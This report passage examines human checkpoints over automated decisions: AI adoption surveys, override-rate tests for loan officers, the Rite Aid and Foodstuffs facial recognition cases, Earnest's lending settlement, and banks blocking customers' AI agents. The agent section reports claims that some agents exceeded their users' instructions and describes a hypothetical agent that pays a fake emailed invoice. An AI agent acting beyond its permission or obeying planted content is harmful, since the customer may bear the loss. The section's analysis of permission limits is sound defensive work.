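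The share of firms using AI had risen from 75% to 86% by the 2026 survey (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). Of the high-materiality systems, those with the greatest impact, 53% contained AI from outside suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The 2024 figures imply that about a third of high-materiality uses came from outside. The two surveys may count differently, but if the increase is real, more banks need a named employee who approved a model built by an outside supplier.

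#### A survey by companies that sell the remedy

*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. 76% of banks expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, but only 18% had fully operational, embedded processes for governing AI. The research firm FT Longitude produced the survey with SAS and Microsoft, which presumably paid for it. SAS sells software for managing risk models and Microsoft sells AI, so a report that banks are automating quickly and can't control the results is useful publicity for both.

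The figures may still be accurate, but the wording affects how bad they look. A bank whose governance is nearly finished counts among the 82% without "fully operational" processes. Similarly, the 92% of respondents with at least one language model outside formal governance would include any respondent that had overlooked a single chatbot.

The survey also found that 42% of banks lacked defined "kill switches" for AI models that exceed set limits. This finding is more useful because a bank either has a kill switch or doesn't.

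In the 2026 UK survey, 2% of firms gave AI agents a high degree of autonomy. This figure is hard to compare with the forecast for 2031 because it describes what firms do now, not what bankers expect in five years, so both could be right.

*An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of another global survey, describes disagreements among regulators, firms and vendors about who shares responsibility. The survey report also warns that errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated. That is probably true, but establishing it would require counting errors rather than asking people for their opinions.

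#### Shops

In *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade asks firms throughout the economy which parts of their business use AI, how often, and what it costs. These questions measure adoption, so a supermarket and a fashion shop could both report daily use in pricing even if one lets software change the labels overnight and the other has a manager approve every price. A survey about checkpoints would have to ask who can reject the software's price and how often anyone did so last month.

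### The phone call that isn't on the process map

Interviews can reveal steps missing from both surveys and loan records. For *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin interviewed people involved in lending in Germany.

In one reported traffic-light system, software combines scores from outside agencies with the bank's own assessment. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff can see the scores but normally can't change a green or red result.

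One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who he would never have thought could get a mortgage. He spoke to a caseworker, who found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. The parents had access to this workaround only because their adviser asked. Someone applying online late at night has no adviser to ask for them, and a process map based on the bank's manual would probably omit the workaround.

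Interviews also show what staff believe, which can differ from what happens. A credit risk expert told the researchers that "at the end of the day, it's humans who make the decision". That is true of yellow cases, but if the system works as HIIG describes, clear cases go through without an analyst.

Some employees didn't know whether their bank used AI or fixed rules. HIIG found that most German credit systems still follow if-then rules, so its case study is mainly about automation in general. The confusion still matters, because a fixed rule that leaves out parental benefits does so every time, and an employee who knows this can tell when to object.

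HIIG concludes that human expertise is indispensable in lending. Its interviews are good evidence that staff make exceptions, but not that the exceptions were wise. To judge that, the bank would have to check whether the parents repaid their mortgage.

### What an override rate can tell a supervisor

A low override rate, as noted earlier, can mean a good model or inattentive officers. A few more figures can help a supervisor separate the two. Suppose two more invented banks each have officers review 2,000 refusals a month that a model recommends:

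| | Bank C | Bank D |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals overridden | 20 (1%) | 20 (1%) |
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Typical time per file | 6 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Overrides an auditor found justified | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Bank C's officers catch about 80% of errors, so their 16 justified overrides suggest that the model made about 20 errors (16 ÷ 0.8), of which they missed about four. Bank D's officers catch about 12%, so their 12 justified overrides suggest about 100 errors, and about 88 applicants were wrongly refused. Although the two banks have identical override rates, Bank C has a good model and Bank D has a poor one that hardly anyone checks.

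The estimate for Bank D is rough because there were only 50 planted cases. Its officers' true catch rate could be from about 6% to 24%, which would put the number of real errors between about 50 and 210. Even the low end of that range is more than twice Bank C's figure.

#### How to plant a test case

The bank takes a closed file whose right answer it knows, changes the personal details and attaches a wrong recommendation. The file has to contain evidence that the recommendation is wrong. For example, the payslip might show nine years at one hospital while the model's summary gives three months. Officers should know that the bank runs such tests, but not which files are tests. Someone has to stop the planted cases before the system sends out letters or releases money.

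The estimate above assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the bank plants only obvious contradictions, the estimate will overstate how well officers find real errors. At Bank C, adding 50 planted errors to the 20 real ones also more than triples the number of errors in the queue, and officers who keep finding mistakes may check more carefully than usual. The bank can reduce this effect by spreading the 50 cases over several months.

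#### Time and results

Time per file is better at revealing rushed reviews than at proving care, since nobody can read a 30-page file in 50 seconds, but an officer who takes six minutes may have spent five of them on a personal call. If managers start to reward longer reviews, officers will leave files open for longer. Checking whether officers spend more time on difficult files than on easy ones is more informative.

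Most people whom a bank refuses would have repaid, so the number of defaults among overridden refusals needs to be compared with the number expected by chance. Suppose officers approve 20 applicants whom the model gave a 15% chance of default. If they had picked those applicants at random, about three would default. If only one does, the officers may have chosen well, but random picks would do at least that well about 18% of the time. Over a year, 12 defaults among 240 such loans, instead of the expected 36, would be convincing evidence that they chose well.

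When an officer refuses an applicant the model would have approved, there is no repayment record to check. A supervisor should therefore ask how often officers override the model to approve and how often to refuse, and have a second officer judge some of these refusals without seeing the first decision.

#### High rates and missing files

A high override rate doesn't prove the review is good. At the lender Chen and colleagues studied, the AI had advised against 61% of the loans officers approved, but the officers' average gain was tiny.

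The 61% figure doesn't measure how often officers overrode the AI's refusals, because it leaves out applications that both the AI and the officer refused. For every 1,000 loans the officers approved, they overrode 609 refusals. If they agreed with another 400 refusals, they overrode 60% of the AI's refusals. If they agreed with another 4,000, they overrode 13%. The researchers couldn't find out which is closer, because Chinese privacy rules stop the company from keeping information about rejected applications. Rules like these protect applicants' data, but they also remove the evidence needed to tell whether too many applicants were refused.

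#### Tests the bank already has

Assigning files at random gives a supervisor another check with little extra work. If two officers each receive 500 randomly chosen files and one overrides the model once while the other overrides it 15 times, the quality of the model can't explain the difference. At least one of them is overriding too little or too much, and an auditor can start by reviewing the 15 overrides.

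A bank can also check how loan officers responded to faults it has since discovered. When the new version of the nurse's credit model began to misread employment contracts, officers who were reading payslips should have overridden far more refusals than usual. If the override rate stayed at 1%, the officers either weren't reading payslips or, like the nurse's loan officer, saw the mistake but had no power to correct it.

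## Failures, fines and trials

A firm that never tests its checkpoints may learn of their faults from a regulator. Regulators' documents describe single decisions in more detail than surveys or loan records do, but they vary in how much they prove. A complaint contains allegations, which the company may dispute. In a settlement, the company agrees to pay or to change its practices, often without admitting anything, so no court decides whether the allegations were true. A finding is a regulator's conclusion after an investigation.

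For each case, this section describes where the decision point was, what the AI produced, who could have stopped it, what went wrong or right, and who was held responsible.

### Rite Aid's alerts

Rite Aid, a US drugstore chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between about 2012 and 2020. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company in 2023. According to its complaint, software compared people entering a store with a watchlist of people the company believed had committed or attempted crimes there. When it found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones.

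The decision point was the employee's response to the alert. For most people on the list, the alert carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. The employee could in principle look up from the phone and see that the customer wasn't the person in the photo. But the FTC alleges that the training materials covered false matches briefly or not at all. A later version of the software let staff report a "bad match". The company required these reports, but the FTC says it did nothing to ensure that staff made them.

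Many of the photos were of poor quality, including screenshots from security cameras and pictures from employees' phones. The company allegedly told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to tens of thousands of people.

Over five days, a single photo produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Another photo, uploaded in the Bronx, produced over 1,000 alerts in several months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. An employee in Los Angeles saw one alert and had no way of knowing about the others, but head office could have known about them and acted without a reviewer. A rule suspending any photo that matched faces in two distant cities on the same day would have stopped most of these alerts at almost no cost.

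The FTC alleges that Rite Aid staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them out and accused them of theft in front of their families. According to the complaint, as reported by CBS News, an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. The FTC says Rite Aid didn't track false matches, so nobody knows how many people were treated this way.

Rite Aid disputed the facial recognition allegations but settled. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans the company from using facial recognition for security for five years. If it later uses any automated biometric system, it must have proof of accuracy beforehand, notify people it adds to the system or acts against, and shut the system down if inaccuracy puts customers at risk.

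Rite Aid's first software vendor had disclaimed in writing all responsibility for misidentifications. Rite Aid allegedly went ahead with the product without asking whether anyone had tested it. The company was held responsible for the failure, and its chief executive must certify each year that the company is complying.

### Two people and a threshold

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, tried the same kind of technology in 25 stores from February to September 2024. Two trained employees had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. Each store kept its own watchlist, limited to people whose behaviour had been seriously harmful, and staff couldn't add anyone under 18.

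The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports that the cameras scanned faces nearly 226 million times, counting repeat visits, and that the software raised 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches. Each store had about 70 alerts in seven months, or a little over two a week, so staff had time to look at each one properly.

The system raised an alert when two images matched at 90% or more. Foodstuffs increased this threshold to 92.5% during the trial, and it is now 93%. An employee could easily mistake the match score for the probability that the shopper is the person on the watchlist, but only 69% of alerts were confirmed as matches. Even if the other 534 alerts were all false, the software wrongly flagged only about one scan in 420,000. Such rare errors can still make up a large share of alerts because very few shoppers are on a watchlist.

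#### Counting the mistakes

Scarlatti, the analytics firm that evaluated the trial, found that staff approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those people to leave. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* reports Scarlatti's view that all nine cases resulted from failures in the human process, but the software had also erred by picking out the wrong person first. A chain that records such cases only as human error will retrain its staff and may overlook a bad photo. Foodstuffs retrained its staff, and the law firm Buddle Findlay's summary, *Privacy Commissioner Finds Foodstuffs' Use Of Facial Recognition Technology Justified*, reports that it also raised the match threshold in response to misidentifications.

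The true number of mistakes may be higher than nine. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, by Sagen, a critic of the trial, quotes the full inquiry report as estimating up to 13 failures of the checking process, including cases where staff approached someone without two people having verified the match. In another 104 cases, the store's notes didn't make clear whether the match was right, whether staff had approached the person, or both. Sagen adds the two figures to get 117 failures, which is better read as an upper limit because unclear notes aren't evidence of a wrong approach.

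If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false, staff stopped about 98% of the false alerts if nine others got through the check, or about 82% if 117 did. These are rough estimates, and both are too high if some of the 534 were correct matches that nobody had time to confirm.

Consumer NZ, a consumer group, also points out that staff spoke to only about half the people who triggered an alert, and mistakes often come to light in conversation. Foodstuffs' general counsel said that the company had "gotten it right over 98% of the time". That fits the roughly 870 approaches, nine of which were known to be wrong, but it can't be extended to all 1,742 alerts.

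A second reviewer catches fewer mistakes if he knows what the first one decided. Suppose each of two employees wrongly accepts 10% of false matches. If they judge separately and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If the second nearly always agrees with the first, the figure stays close to 10%. A shop should therefore have each employee answer before hearing the other's opinion.

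#### The finding and its conditions

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner found that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. It described the intrusion on privacy as high, because the cameras capture every visitor's face, but acceptable with the safeguards. It wasn't confident that the software, developed overseas, was free of bias against Māori and Pacific people, so it insisted on human checks before anyone acts on an alert. It also expected Foodstuffs to monitor whether skin tone affects accuracy and how staff respond.

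Human checks alone are a weak remedy for this kind of bias. Suppose the software wrongly flags Māori shoppers twice as often as others, and staff catch 90% of false matches in both groups. Māori shoppers would still be wrongly approached twice as often. Only monitoring by group would reveal this, which makes that condition at least as important as the second reviewer.

Scarlatti estimated that the system reduced serious harm in the stores by 16%, or around 100 incidents. Sagen notes that the planned comparison with other stores failed when those stores stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluators relied more on changes over time. That makes the estimate less certain, since crime can rise or fall for other reasons. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives an estimate of 13%, or 369 incidents, for the longer period to July 2026.

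Whether that benefit justifies the mistakes depends partly on who suffers them. One misidentified shopper said she had never felt so powerless as when she had to explain in front of her son that she wasn't a thief, according to an interview with the broadcaster RNZ quoted by the Rotorua Daily Post. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that she took her case to New Zealand's Human Rights Review Tribunal, claiming that the technology was discriminatory. The Commissioner found the trial lawful overall, but that doesn't settle whether the store treated her lawfully.

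#### The two chains side by side

| | Rite Aid (the FTC's allegations) | Foodstuffs trial (mainly the Commissioner's findings) |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlist | Tens of thousands of people; a photo could trigger alerts across the country | One list per store, for serious harm only |
| Accuracy controls | No accuracy test before launch | Threshold of 90%, later 92.5% |
| Who checked an alert | The employee who received it, usually with an instruction to approach | Two trained employees |
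| Records of false matches | None reliable | Kept, with gaps |
| Known wrongful approaches | "Numerous" | Nine, of whom staff asked two to leave |
| Result | Settlement with a five-year ban | Lawful, with conditions |

This isn't an experiment. Facial recognition improved greatly between the two periods, so the second reviewer can't take credit for the whole difference.

Keeping the lists separate may matter as much. Suppose the chance that a stranger's face matches any one photo is 1 in 100 million, and a store has 10,000 visitors a week. With 100 photos on its list, the software makes a million comparisons a week and produces a false alert about once every two years. With 30,000 photos, it makes 300 million comparisons and produces three false alerts a week. Separate lists also prevent a photo taken in the Bronx from being matched to a shopper in Los Angeles.

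Foodstuffs has since written down more of the process. Staff take no action unless two people confirm a match. Two people also have to approve each addition to the watchlist, and the stores review their lists quarterly for problems such as photos that cause too many false matches. This review matters to shoppers who look like someone on the list, because they may trigger an alert on every visit and can't ask to be removed from a list they aren't on.

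### Earnest's overrides

At Earnest, a US student lender, staff allegedly had broad freedom to overrule the model. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the state's allegations and the terms of the July 2025 settlement. Earnest paid $2.5 million but made no admissions and denies the allegations.

Its process allegedly had three stages. A "prescreen" could reject people before they submitted a full application, a "quick decline" stage could reject more, and the last stage used a risk score to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. The first two stages used "knockout rules", which were fixed conditions that an applicant had to meet.

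#### The checkpoint that existed on paper

Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. According to the state, underwriters overrode the model on their own until 2018, on both approvals and prices. Another policy listed five pages of factors for them to consider, without explaining how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for instance, give better terms to someone who worked at a top law firm.

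Price overrides deserve as much attention as approvals. On a $60,000 loan over ten years, cutting the rate from 7% to 6% saves the borrower about $3,660. If one applicant gets that discount and another with similar finances doesn't, neither is likely to find out. The state alleges that applicants in similar circumstances sometimes got different outcomes, and that employees worried in internal chats about colleagues misapplying adjustments.

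Earnest allegedly had no established way of recording these overrides. Without one, it couldn't have checked how overridden loans were later repaid or whether the discounts went mostly to one group. The state also alleges that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to reproduce the earlier lending decisions. If so, the later model could have reproduced an underwriter's preference for law firms even after managers took away his power to override the software.

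#### Rules and reasons

Until September 2017, one of Earnest's models scored applicants partly on their college's "cohort default rate", the average rate at which its former students default on loans. The state alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. No single applicant's file would have shown this disparity, and the state alleges that Earnest never tested the model for it.

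Until June 2023, a knockout rule also rejected every applicant who was neither a US citizen nor a green card holder (a permanent resident). The rule applied at the prescreen, before anyone had assessed whether the applicant could repay, so the underwriters' freedom to override the score did not help these applicants.

The refusal letters had a separate fault. Employees who declined an application chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. If the real reason wasn't listed, they allegedly picked another, which could give the customer a false account of her own finances. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific one, the file went to an employee who couldn't see why the credit model had declined the application and had to guess. US law requires lenders to give the true reasons.

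Earnest also required that its compliance officer receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair-lending policy. The state alleges that the officer never received any. An auditor who read only the policy would have missed such a lapse.

#### What the settlement requires

The settlement holds the company, Earnest, responsible and requires it to appoint a chair for an algorithmic oversight team and a steward for the knockout rules. The steward keeps a list of every rule, its threshold and the dates it was in use. The list includes simple cut-offs that a bank's routine model checks can miss.

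For each application, Earnest also has to keep a record of the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used the prediction, the decision and price, and the loan's repayment history. It must document underwriters' decisions and have controls to ensure their overrides don't break the law. These records would let it compare underwriters' decisions with the model's predictions, at least for loans it made. The settlement doesn't require Earnest to plant test cases or otherwise measure whether overrides improve decisions.

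### An Apple Card limit nobody could explain

The Apple Card inquiry shows that a suspicious result can have a lawful explanation. In 2019, some customers complained that the card, issued by the bank Goldman Sachs, gave women much lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

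The decision point was the credit limit, which an algorithm helped set. Lenders assess each person's own credit record, but many couples assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same limit. A couple's records can differ sharply if, for example, the husband has held a mortgage and three cards in his name for 15 years while his wife has used his cards as an additional cardholder.

When the department asked months later, the bank could identify the reasons for the decisions that people had complained about. Customers had found it much harder to get an explanation, and the department criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. The bank could have avoided much of the suspicion if the employee who took a customer's call had been able to see and explain those reasons.

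### When the customer sends an agent

The AI in these cases belonged to the firm or its supplier. In 2026, large US banks had to deal with software that their customers had chosen, and some banks denied it access.

*JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that it wouldn't let just any outside agent into customer accounts. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) quotes him as calling such access "just too risky for clants and for JPMorgan" and says, citing unnamed sources, that Morgan Stanley had also blocked outside agents. Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said that it was blocking unauthorised agents and that the daily count he received was "not many".

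There is little evidence of harm so far. The news site Axios reported that some agents appeared to have gone beyond their users' instructions, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Morgan Stanley had seen no rogue agents, according to a person familiar with the matter. These reports include no findings by regulators.

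#### Did she ask for this payment?

The problem is real even if the incidents turn out to be few. Suppose a woman gives an AI agent her banking password and asks it to pay her electricity bill, which is usually about €120. The agent opens a fake invoice in her email and sends €1,200 to a fraudster. The bank sees the right password and an ordinary payment instruction. Its fraud screen is designed to detect a thief pretending to be the customer, but here the customer did authorise the agent, though not to make this payment.

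A person in the banking industry told reporters that banks can't treat such transactions as unauthorised if the customer shared her login details. US banks generally have to refund unauthorised electronic transfers, so a customer who shared her details may bear the loss from a payment she never wanted.

To prevent this, the bank needs to know that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and whether a payment falls within that permission. The bank can't learn any of this from a shared password, which gives the agent the same access as the customer. A separate login would identify the agent. The customer could then set limits in the bank's own app, such as a list of payees, a maximum amount and an end date. The bank would enforce those limits and ask her to confirm anything outside them.

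A customer who has to confirm her AI agent's payments would be the human in the loop, with the same weaknesses as a loan officer. If the agent makes 40 payments a month and she has to confirm each one, she will soon tap "yes" without reading. If 37 of them fall within her limits and need no confirmation, she has only three to read. The confirmation also has to show the payee and amount as the bank received them, since a summary written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake.

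Limits won't catch everything. An agent allowed to pay a customer's electricity company up to €150 could still pay the same bill twice. To catch this, the bank could compare the payment with recent ones, or delay an unusual payment long enough for the customer to cancel it.

Blocking all outside agents avoids these difficulties, but it also shuts out customers with good reasons to use one, such as someone whose poor eyesight makes the bank's app hard to use. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, since an agent could move idle savings to a rival that pays more interest. Wurster said that Schwab wanted control over "authentication and the experience". Authentication is a security matter, but wanting control over the experience may be partly about keeping the customer. Dimon did not rule out approved agents, and he said that JPMorgan was developing tools to deal with the risk.

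If a bank approves an agent, someone at the bank must be accountable for that decision. The customer chose the agent, its maker wrote the software and the bank accepted the payment, so each can blame the other two for a loss. An agreement made before the first payment could state who bears the loss when the agent exceeds its limits, when the bank fails to enforce them, and when the customer has set them too high.

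### Failures without a total

One well-documented case can show that a kind of failure is possible. If the state's allegations are accurate, Earnest's underwriters ignored an approval rule for years. A lender can check for the same fault by asking its compliance officer for the last certificate received. A chain with facial recognition can search for any photo that has triggered alerts in an implausible number of stores.

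Published cases can't show how often checkpoints fail, because they aren't a random sample. When a reviewer stops a false match or corrects a bad refusal, regulators have nothing to investigate, and many failures never reach them either. Ten published failures could mean 20 in total if regulators hear of half, or 500 if they hear of one in 50. Regulators also choose the most striking examples for their complaints, so the photo that matched in 130 stores is unlikely to be typical even of Rite Aid.

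The Foodstuffs trial comes closest to giving a rate, because the stores counted their alerts whether or not anything went wrong. Its weak point is the alerts that nobody followed up. Two employees who hadn't seen the first decision could judge a random sample of these again so that the chain could estimate how many were false. They would have to do it the same day, because the system deletes the matched images at midnight to protect shoppers' privacy.
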